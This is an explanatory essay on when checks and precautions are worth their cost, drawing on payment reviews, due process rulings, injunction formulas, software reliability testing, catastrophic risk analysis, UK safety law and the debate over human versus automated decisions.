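The reviewers in the payment example check the details before the money leaves. A company could also send the money first and check afterwards, or wait for someone to complain. Both are quicker, and they may be cheaper if the company can recover most of a wrong payment. The choice depends on how much of the harm the company can undo, how long a mistake goes unnoticed, and what it costs to delay correct payments.

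### Getting the money back

Suppose the supplier always reports a missing payment, and the company then recovers 90% of the money at no cost. A wrong payment now loses $500 instead of $5,000, so the expected loss without a check falls from $250 to

0.05 × $5,000 × 0.1 = $25.

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors therefore saves $22.50 instead of $225, barely more than the $20 fee.

Almost any delay would cost more than that $2.50 margin. If waiting for the reviewer costs $30 on each correct payment, perhaps in lost early-payment discounts, the average delay cost is 0.95 × $30 = $28.50. The reviewer then costs $48.50 in total and saves $22.50, so the company should pay first. If it could recover nothing, the reviewer would save $225, and the company should wait for the review.

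Recovery also depends on someone noticing the mistake. A supplier that has not been paid will complain, but one that has been overpaid may keep quiet. The two middle rows of this table assume that nobody complains, so the company recovers money only if a reviewer finds the mistake.

| Share of a wrong payment the company can recover | Cost with no review | Cost of reviewing first | Cost of reviewing afterwards |
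|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250.00 | $73.50 | $270.00 |
| 90%, if a reviewer finds the mistake the next day | $250.00 | $73.50 | $67.50 |
| 50%, if a reviewer finds the mistake a month later | $250.00 | $73.50 | $157.50 |
| 90%, and the supplier reports every mistake | $25.00 | $51.00 | $45.00 |

Reviewing the next day is slightly cheaper than reviewing first because it avoids the delay. If the reviewer takes a month, much of the money has gone, and reviewing first costs less than half as much. In the bottom row, the company does best with no reviewer unless recovering a wrong payment takes more than about $578 of staff time.

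### Back pay for someone who cannot wait

The same reasoning affected how much procedure George Eldridge received before his disability benefits stopped. A recipient who eventually won would get every missing payment, so Justice Powell considered only the recipient's interest in having the income in the meantime. He also accepted that the length of a wrongful cut-off matters, and recipients typically waited more than a year for a decision.

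Back pay works well for people who can borrow, but less well for those who can't, who need the benefits most. Suppose an agency wrongly stops someone's $300 a month for a year. If she can borrow the money at 10% simple interest, she pays about $195 in interest, and the $3,600 of back pay covers what she borrowed. If she can't borrow, she may lose her home, and the $3,600 will arrive too late to save it.

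Powell recognised this problem elsewhere in his opinion. The law normally required Eldridge to finish the agency's own appeals before suing, and he had not. Powell let the case go ahead because Eldridge had at least a plausible claim that a wrongful cut-off would harm him in a way "not recompensable through retroactive payments". But in deciding the case, Powell relied on the assumption that most recipients would have other support.

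A later remedy also has to be worth pursuing, unlike the Chicago drivers' appeal, which cost more than they could win back. The city argued that it was not to blame, because it did not set the court's fee. Posner replied that the city was free to appoint its own appeal officers.

### Acting before a hearing

On 2 October 1906, Chicago health officials went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy such food at once. The warehouse refused to hand it over, so the officials shut down its whole business. The warehouse sued, arguing that the owner was entitled to a hearing first.

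In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let officials destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. Justice Peckham reasoned that the state has a duty to protect people's lives and health, and that rotten food kept for sale endangers both. The owner could still get a hearing afterwards by suing the officials who destroyed his poultry, and they would have to pay unless a jury found that it had been unfit to eat. Officials who act before a hearing therefore bear some of the risk of being wrong, which gives them a reason to inspect carefully.

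The warehouse had two good objections. It said the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, which left plenty of time for a hearing, and that destroying it would destroy the evidence the owner needed for his lawsuit. The Court held that legislators had wide discretion over whether to require a hearing, even for food that would keep. But the city could have sealed the barrels and held the hearing later, which would have protected the public just as quickly and preserved the evidence, for the price of storage. The danger was a good reason to take the poultry off the market without a hearing, but a much weaker reason to destroy it. The danger also didn't justify closing the warehouse, which Peckham called "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the warehouse's lawyer had set that complaint aside.

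Nobody can schedule a hearing before a prison guard carelessly loses an inmate's belongings. In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), the Supreme Court explained that when officials act in random and unauthorised ways like this, a lawsuit afterwards can satisfy due process. The Court treated this as an application of the Mathews test, in an unusual case where the value of a prior safeguard is close to zero.

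Richard Homar's case was harder, because his employer could easily have spoken to him first. He was a police officer at a state university in Pennsylvania. On 26 August 1992 state police arrested him in a drug raid and charged him with a felony, and the university immediately suspended him without pay. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a unanimous US Supreme Court held that it did not have to hear him beforehand. Justice Scalia gave three reasons:

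- Losing pay for a short time is a fairly small harm if a hearing follows promptly.
- The state has a strong interest in quickly removing police officers who face felony charges.
- The arrest and charges already showed that there were reasonable grounds for the suspension, which is all that a hearing beforehand would have been meant to establish.

Scalia considered the third reason the most important. The university could have protected the public by suspending Homar with pay, but Scalia held that the Constitution did not require taxpayers to fund that.

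When the university's lawyer argued the case before the US Supreme Court, one justice observed that the lower court had required only that Homar get a chance to say why he should keep his pay, not a full hearing. Giving him that chance would have taken very little effort. But if the university was going to suspend any officer facing a felony charge, whatever he said, listening to him first would not have changed the decision.

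The university had less reason to delay Homar's hearing once prosecutors' charges against him were dropped on 1 September, but it left him unpaid and did not hear his side until 18 September. Even then, officials did not tell him that the police had reported a confession, so he could not respond to it. He eventually received full back pay for the suspension, though the university demoted him to groundskeeper. The Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether his hearing had come soon enough. Allred (1997), in *Supreme Court Rules on Due Process Rights of Suspended Employees*, advised public employers in North Carolina to treat thirty days as the maximum for such a suspension.

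An earlier Supreme Court ruling would have required the university to give Homar at least a limited hearing before firing him. An employer can reverse a suspension more easily than a dismissal, so it can reasonably do less checking before suspending someone.

### Which mistake to risk

Judges face the same problem of timing when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side until the trial. The trial is the full check, but the parties may suffer harm before it takes place. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, proposed that a judge should grant the injunction only if

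P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting. Either side can also include harm to other people.

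Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would lose $3 million without the injunction, while the defendant would lose $1 million with it. If neither could recover anything later, refusing the injunction has an expected cost of $1.2 million and granting it has an expected cost of $600,000, so the judge should grant it. But if the defendant could repay 90% of the plaintiff's loss after the trial, only $300,000 of that loss is irreparable. The expected cost of refusing then falls to $120,000, so the judge should refuse the injunction.

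In the actual case, Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, had declared that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers. Posner thought the distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and probably could not pay damages. He gave less weight to the difficulty of measuring the loss, since a court that has to guess is as likely to award too much as too little.

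The injunction could also harm Hospital Products, so the trial judge had required the distributor to post a $5 million bond to cover any damage if the order proved wrong. Posner acknowledged that this money might come too late to save Hospital Products, but he upheld the injunction.

Judge Swygert dissented, objecting mainly that nobody could measure P, Hp or Hd, and that the majority had not tried. He argued that decisions about injunctions have to be flexible, and that a formula would give judges a false sense of security and encourage lawyers to dress up their arguments with numbers. He also saw no reason to have the formula if, as Posner claimed, it added nothing to the traditional test. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, a judge called the formula "intellectually diverting" and noted that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional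 standards.

Posner agreed that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and said he meant the formula only to show how they fit together. Rough estimates are enough for that. If the plaintiff stands to lose about three times as much as the defendant, a 25% chance of winning is enough to justify the injunction. If the harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than even chance. Swygert applied this second rule himself when he argued that the distributor had not shown it was likely enough to win, so his objection is stronger against the algebra than against weighing the two mistakes.

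The company can also use the formula to decide whether to hold a payment while someone investigates. Suppose again that it can recover 90% of a wrong payment and that holding a correct one costs $30. For a payment with a 5% chance of error, the expected cost is $25 for sending and $28.50 for holding, so the company should send it. If the automated check from the earlier example has flagged the payment, the chance of error is 32%, and the expected cost is about $161 for sending and about $20 for holding. The company should therefore hold the payments that the check flags and send the others.

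### Holding, splitting and capping

A holding period helps only if someone might discover a problem during it. If the company tells the supplier which account it is about to pay and waits a day, the supplier can object. Waiting without telling anyone or checking anything will probably only delay a payment to the wrong account.

Staged release means taking a small part of the action first and watching what happens. The company could send $50, ask the supplier whether it arrived, and then send the other $4,950. Even if it could never recover the $50, the expected loss would be 0.05 × $50 = $2.50. Adding the $28.50 cost of the delay brings the total to $31, plus the time spent asking, compared with $73.50 for a reviewer. As before, the company must call the supplier on a number it already has, because otherwise a fraudster could confirm that the $50 had arrived. It must also wait for the answer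 before sending more, since ten payments of $500 sent in a row to the wrong account would lose as much as a single payment of $5,000.

Staging is even more useful when one fault can affect many payments. Suppose new software sends every payment to the wrong account, and nobody notices for two days. A company that makes 1,000 payments a day would misdirect 2,000 of them. If it had tried the software on 1% of payments first, it would have misdirected 20.

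When an action can't be split, a milder one may still be possible. Sealing the poultry and suspending Homar with pay would both have dealt with the immediate danger and left less harm to undo. The milder action has costs, such as storage or wages, but is worth taking if it avoids a larger expected loss.

A spending limit lets small payments through without review. If the reviewer's fee and the delay together cost $48.50 and a wrong payment can't be recovered, review is worthwhile above about $1,080. If suppliers report every mistake and the company can recover 90%, the limit rises to about $10,800. Both figures assume that delay costs the same for payments of any size. The company also needs a limit on the daily total, or a faulty system could send hundreds of payments just below the review limit. Even a generous limit would have prevented most of the trading bot's $441,000 loss.

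A temporary action isn't necessarily reversible. Before granting the injunction against Hospital Products, the trial judge issued a twenty-day emergency order. The company did 99% of its business with the distributor, and the order stopped it from selling directly to anyone else in the United States. The company dismissed its employees, and within six days a receiver had taken charge. Swygert thought the court's orders had helped destroy the company. Posner doubted this, because Hospital Products had never asked the trial judge to lift the injunction. But a judge who expects an order to last only twenty days still has to ask whether the company can survive that long.

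## What if the loss would be catastrophic and its probability is poorly known?

Rough estimates are good enough for many payment decisions, but they are much less useful when a mistake would be disastrous and nobody has seen one happen.

Suppose that software controls a plant that makes chlorine for a city's drinking water, and that a wrong command could cause an explosion costing $10 billion. A new check would remove this risk for $1,000 a year. Under the marginal rule, whether to add it depends on the chance of an explosion:

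| Chance of an explosion each year | Expected loss each year | Worth $1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $10 | No |
| 1 in a million | $10,000 | Yes |
| 1 in a thousand | $10 million | Yes |

The check costs a hundred times what it saves if the annual chance of an explosion is one in a billion, but it saves ten times what it costs if the chance is one in a million. Experience will hardly help the company learn which figure is right, because it will almost certainly see no explosion in 50 years either way. The chance of one over that period is one in 20 million in the first case and one in 20,000 in the second.

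### What three million successes prove

The company can test the software on simulated commands. If it fails on a fraction p of them, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of one in a million, that chance drops to 5% when

0.999999^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 million.

The company therefore needs about 3 million failure-free trials to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. 95% confidence means that software with a failure rate of one in a million or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this software is good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test. If the company allows for one failure during the test, it needs about 4.7 million trials.

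A thousand trials without a failure are evidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For $5,000 payments, that limits the expected loss to about $15 each, which may be acceptable. For a command that could blow up the plant, the expected loss could still be as high as $30 million. The trials also have to resemble real use, and someone has to know the right answer to each one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft or reactors. A typical requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during ten hours of operation. Software that reliable would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still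 take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Programmers can instead fix each bug they find and predict reliability from the trend in the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

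Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a system running once a second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can also miss rare shared errors. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see it, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than they had calculated.

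Software that acts rarely is easier to test. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure drops to about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that this is optimistic, because slower systems tend to need more computing time for each input, and checking the answers also takes time.

Other specialists agree that testing has limits. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically claim are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding systems, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A system may well be that reliable, but the company can't show this by testing alone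 and has to rely partly on arguments about how the software works or the physics of the plant.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Arguments can have mistakes in them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it is really giving the chance if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

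P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. For the chlorine plant, this would raise the expected loss from $10 to about $10,000 a year, so the $1,000 check would be worth paying for.

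One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

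A similar problem affected the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but relied on about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found that the analysis had overlooked something: the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but nobody could have known that before finding the flaw.

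The chance of a flaw in a risk analysis matters more when the probability it reports is lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the risk of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. When the reported probability is that low, practically all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

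The weak point in the correction is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate, but reply that very small values need their own justification. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument.

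By their reasoning, a second argument from different premises is a better check than a more refined calculation, because refining the calculation doesn't address the chance that the report's whole approach is mistaken. If the second argument also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws are shared, it falls only to about one in 10 million. The later study of black holes at CERN combined three arguments in this way: that black holes should evaporate, that any which did not evaporate should keep their electric charge, and that stars would already have been destroyed if stable, neutral black holes were dangerous.

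### Small risks that cost nothing to remove

Sometimes nobody needs to know how small the probability is. In October 1951, careless engineers on the ship Wagon Mound let a lot of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two ships. Two days later it caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it, and the fire badly damaged both ships.

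The trial judge found that the spilled oil was very hard to ignite on water, and that reasonable officers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances. He therefore rejected the shipowners' negligence claim. Lord Reid reversed that ruling in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). He held that a reasonable person may neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, since spilling the oil was an offence and wasted the oil.

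Lord Reid contrasted this with *Bolton v. Stone*, in which a cricket ball hit a woman standing in a road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, and a ball was likely to hit somebody only once in several thousand years. The club was entitled to disregard such a small risk in the circumstances, although Lord Reid thought the result would have been different if the activity had been unlawful.

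This agrees with the Hand formula, since a precaution that costs nothing is worth taking at any probability above zero. But the court only had to decide whether the risk was real or far-fetched, which is much easier than telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The same approach works for an automated system about to delete a database. If a backup takes a minute and costs a few cents, there is little point in calculating the probability that the deletion is a mistake. The ruling is less useful for deciding whether to run a check that would cost millions.

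### Weighting the scales towards safety

British safety law can require a precaution even if it costs slightly more than it saves. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and held that the owner is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

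Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors that the bias towards safety should grow with the risk, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and because the bias partly makes up for imprecise estimates. HSE has no formula for when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits, but it offers some rules of thumb. A safety measure may cost up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

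HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a plant explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Preventing it over the plant's remaining 25 years is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. If that value is multiplied by ten, the owner might have to spend about £93,000.

The factor still multiplies an estimated probability. If the true chance of the explosion is one in 1,000, preventing it is worth £928,300, and even the £93,000 limit is ten times too low. HSE therefore doesn't let companies rely on the calculation alone. Companies can't use it to avoid established good practice, and they should test how much the result depends on uncertain inputs.

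British politicians and lawyers are now arguing over whether the standard demands too much. SHP, a health and safety magazine, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 act that now governs workplace safety. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judge in *Quantum v Baker* called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended in November 2025 that measures should simply be proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government undertook to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

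The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* attributes much of the cost of British reactors to the safety standard. The free-market think tank argues that regulators are blamed if they approve a faulty design but bear none of the cost when they demand another change, which is a real bias in their incentives. But the institute also attributes France's success to building one design repeatedly, so the safety standard can't explain the whole difference. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Stirling and Johnstone argue that the case for deregulation rests on assumption and downplays safety risks.

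### Working backwards, or ignoring the odds

Posner suggested another way round the missing probability in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Instead of estimating the probability and working out how much to spend, he divided present spending by the size of the loss to find the probability that the spending implies. If the owner of the chlorine plant spends $1,000 a year to prevent a $10 billion explosion, the implied probability is

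$1,000 / $10 billion = 1 in 10 million.

Engineers who can't agree on the exact risk may still agree that it is higher than this implied probability. If so, the owner is probably spending too little. The division assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, the implied probability doubles. The result also doesn't show that anyone chose that level of risk, because the owner may never have thought about it.

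Maximin means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of the probabilities. For the $5,000 payment, the worst outcome of sending is losing $5,000, and the worst outcome of declining is the $100 cost, so the company would decline every payment. A check would not change that decision if it had even a slight chance of missing an error. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for situations in which people can't judge the probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could suffer something intolerable under the alternatives. Paying suppliers meets none of these conditions.

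Precautionary rules are usually milder. Some require whoever wants to act to show that the action is safe, but hardly any new software could pass if that meant proving a tiny failure rate by testing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to justify precautions. One objection is that anyone could then block almost any action by claiming that it might destroy the world. The paper replies that for AI the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, which answers the objection for AI but leaves open how probable a disaster must be to justify precautions elsewhere. Ord and colleagues reply more generally that if there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

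### Two people for every weapon

Fixed requirements set how much verification is needed in advance, rather than leaving it to a calculation each time. Under the US military's two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

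Nobody knows the probability that an officer will try to misuse a weapon on a given day, and the officer on duty would be the wrong person to estimate it. A fixed rule requiring a second person is also more reliable under pressure, because a tired crew can't decide that tonight's risk is too small to need one. An inspector can see at once whether a crew has complied.

The rule requires paying a second person on many thousands of days when nothing goes wrong. It also protects against only some failures. A lone saboteur would need an accomplice, but two people who receive the same false order may both obey it. The second person may also stop paying attention, as can happen with nurses' double checks.

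Fixed requirements can also be badly matched to the risk. British planning policy for nuclear power stations includes a pass-or-fail limit on the number of people living nearby. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *Too Close To Home* (2026) that the test divides the area within 30 kilometres into rings and segments and gives more weight to people close to the reactor. Developers know what is required, but a site that narrowly fails can't make up for it with other advantages, and the industry has criticised the decision to keep the limit despite advances in reactor design.

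### When waiting is the danger

Precaution can itself lead to catastrophe. The UK government argues that if excessive caution delays low-carbon electricity from nuclear power, climate change may irreversibly damage the environment that regulators are trying to protect. The argument depends on how much sooner reactors would open under looser rules and on what would otherwise supply the electricity, but a decision about how much caution to require should account for the harm that delay could cause.

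The chlorine plant has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the company could close it for a month to look for faults. If an explosion would cost $10 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the expected loss from running the plant for that month is about $833. But without chlorine, there might be a one-in-10,000 chance of a waterborne epidemic that also costs $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 million. Running the plant would be the safer choice even if the estimated chance of an explosion were a thousand times too low.

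Maximin ranks these options equally, because their worst outcomes are equally bad. Ord and colleagues' correction also applies to both, since a report that the closure is harmless may be as flawed as a report that the plant is safe. The company should look for an option that reduces both risks, such as stockpiling chlorine before it closes the plant. It might also require two people to approve a command that raises the pressure, while letting anyone shut the plant down in an emergency.

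Declining without a check, which made sense for very large payments, therefore works only when there is a safe way to decline. People who believe in deterrence think refusing to act carries risk even with nuclear weapons. They want crews to be able to launch promptly when authorised, and nobody to be able to launch without authority. Requiring ten people instead of two for a launch would make unauthorised use less likely, but it might also make the deterrent less credible.

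### Losses nobody can pay for

Even if everyone knew the probability, the threat of a lawsuit might not persuade the plant's owner to buy the $1,000 check. Suppose the chance of an explosion is one in a million per year and the owner has assets of $50 million. The expected loss to everyone is $10,000 a year, but a court can't collect more than the owner has. Its expected liability is

0.000001 × $50 million = $50.

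Even if courts always find the owner liable, it saves money by skipping the check. An explosion ten times as large would give the owner no more reason to be careful, because it would still lose only $50 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is most severe for the risks that most need checking, and a company can make it worse by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

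Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive. If the owner has to insure the full $10 billion, the insurer has a reason to charge more for a plant without the check, or to refuse cover. But the insurer also has to estimate a probability that nobody knows, it may be unable to pay $10 billion, and some disasters might leave no court to order payment.

A regulator can require the check before anything goes wrong, regardless of how much the owner could pay afterwards. HSE also ignores a company's finances when it decides which precautions are reasonable, so a company can't justify running a dangerous plant with fewer safeguards by saying it can't afford more.

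## Can people be owed a check that costs more than it saves?

If Richard Homar's university would have suspended him whatever he said, the marginal rule gives no reason to let him speak first. Many people would say the university owed him the chance anyway, and some legal scholars have tried to explain why.

### What a count of errors leaves out

The best-known attempt appeared in the same year as the ruling on Eldridge's disability benefits. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), complained that the Mathews test concentrates on technique and neglects the values that due process serves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

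- The test counts only the gains and losses that result from correct and incorrect decisions.
- Due process also serves other values, including dignity and equality.
- A procedure can serve those values without making decisions more accurate.
- Courts that apply the test will therefore sometimes refuse people a procedure they should have had.

The description of the test is mostly fair, because Justice Powell gave no separate weight to a disabled worker's interest in being heard. A judge could stretch "the private interest" to include it, but the test's second factor covers only the risk of error.

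Mashaw wrote in 1981 that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that denying them the chance to do so denies their self-worth. When the agency accuses a worker of exaggerating his back pain, he may want to respond even if he expects to lose.

Equality matters because an average can hide who bears the errors. Suppose an agency decides cases by letter and gets 5% of them wrong. Its error rate is 1% for people who write well and 21% for the fifth who don't. Another procedure costs the same and has a 5% error rate for both groups. If each error does the same harm, the two procedures are equally good under the marginal rule, but someone who writes badly has good reason to prefer the second.

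Counting errors also leaves out a third value, tradition. The Supreme Court has referred to a "deep-rooted historic tradition that everyone should have his own day in court". Tradition is a weaker reason to require a check, since an old practice may have survived because nobody added up what it cost.

Some critics of the Eldridge ruling don't rely on any of these values. Kubitschek's *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (1989) accepted the test but argued that the Court had relied on wrong assumptions about the benefits programme. By then Congress had passed a temporary law that let disabled recipients keep their benefits until they lost a hearing. The law's stated purpose was to ease financial and emotional hardship. Financial hardship already counts under the Mathews test, so supporting Mashaw's argument requires a case in which being heard matters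 even though it prevents little hardship.

### Do people value being heard when it changes nothing?

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had an experimenter set a goal for 179 students doing a task. Some students could give their views before the goal was set. Others could do so only afterwards, when it was too late to affect the decision, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained only part of the difference.

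The students had little at stake, and a fairness rating doesn't measure how much anyone would give up to be heard. If the benefit is the feeling of having been heard, an agency could provide it by holding hearings after it has made up its mind. Someone who cares about dignity would call that an insult, even if people were satisfied. Ratings like these are evidence that people want to be heard, but they don't show whether officials treated them with respect.

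The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have also linked being heard by officials to obeying the law afterwards. A cost-benefit test could include any such effect as an ordinary benefit. But Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, challenged the evidence for it. One difficulty is that people already inclined to obey the law may also be more inclined to think that officials treated them fairly.

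### A human decision or a better machine

Automation makes the question harder to avoid, because if software makes fewer mistakes than officials do, requiring an official means accepting more errors as well as paying more.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that people should have a human decision-maker in all but the most trivial or routine cases. It relies partly on an idea from the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who think that in a democracy, anyone who judges others should be open to the same kind of judgment. An official who sends someone to prison could be sent there too, and knows what losing an income would be like, while software can't be imprisoned or lose an income. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think being open to the same judgment matters even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

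Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready for, and that automated decisions often rely too much on whatever can be quantified. But they recognise that people often review an algorithm's output badly, so having an official check the result may not bring back the considerations that automation left out.

A right to contest a decision is more modest, since it requires only that people can point out what went wrong and get an answer. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it. In Michigan, an automated system charged more than 40,000 people with wrongly claiming benefits, and 93% of the charges later proved wrong. At that error rate, even a costly review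 would probably have saved more than it cost, so the Michigan case doesn't help us decide whether people are owed a check that costs more than it saves.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right to a human decision. He argues that machines often make fewer errors than people in high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, and that human corrections can make the results worse. When probation officers overrode a statistical assessment of who would reoffend, overall accuracy fell. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply.

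Another problem is that the people who appeal may not be those with the best case. In a shorter piece for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If the reviewers are fallible, they will raise some of those grades.

Suppose software wrongly refuses housing assistance to 200 people and rightly refuses it to 1,800. An official then hears appeals from 100 of the people wrongly refused and 600 of those rightly refused.

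| How often the official is right | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 30 fewer |
| 80% | 80 | 120 | 40 more |

The official has to be right about 86% of the time to keep the number of errors from rising. But if wrongly refusing someone a home does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly granting one, even the official who is right 80% of the time reduces the total harm, before counting the official's salary. Huq is right that overturning a correct refusal does harm, since the assistance might have gone to someone who needed it, but that harm need not equal the harm of a wrong refusal.

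His evidence also comes largely from predictions and sentencing. Taylor's problem was a mistaken record, and an official with the right documents may be much better at spotting such a mistake than at predicting who will commit another crime. Huq replies that if the software often lacks relevant facts, the agency should improve its data rather than rely on each victim to appeal. That would help people who never appeal, but it would come too late for someone who needs housing this month.

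Huq also does not accept that dignity favours people over machines. A rushed official may humiliate a welfare applicant or dislike her, and she might prefer an impersonal program. He suspects that the wish for a human decision may be little more than an aesthetic preference that later generations won't share. *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, supports him with the example of eBay, where customers who have used the automated system for settling disputes are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. But losing a sale is much less serious than losing a home, and the customers may have liked the speed or the refund.

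Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from software that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets its industry's standards, and respects privacy, equality and due process. He excludes decisions that call for moral judgment and those where there is nothing suitable to predict. Within these limits, he has a strong case against assuming that a human decision is more accurate or more respectful. His case is weaker against the view that the state should have to face the people it punishes. He doesn't find that view compelling, but admits that he can't fully refute it.

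### Two results in a thousand

Suppose a school suspends students for fighting when a teacher's report and a video both identify them. Before each suspension, a deputy head could spend ten minutes explaining the evidence to the student and listening to the reply, which would cost $20. In 1,000 such meetings, two students turn out to be innocent, and a wrongful suspension does $1,000 of harm. The meetings cost $20,000 and prevent $2,000 of harm, so on average each one costs $18 more than it saves.

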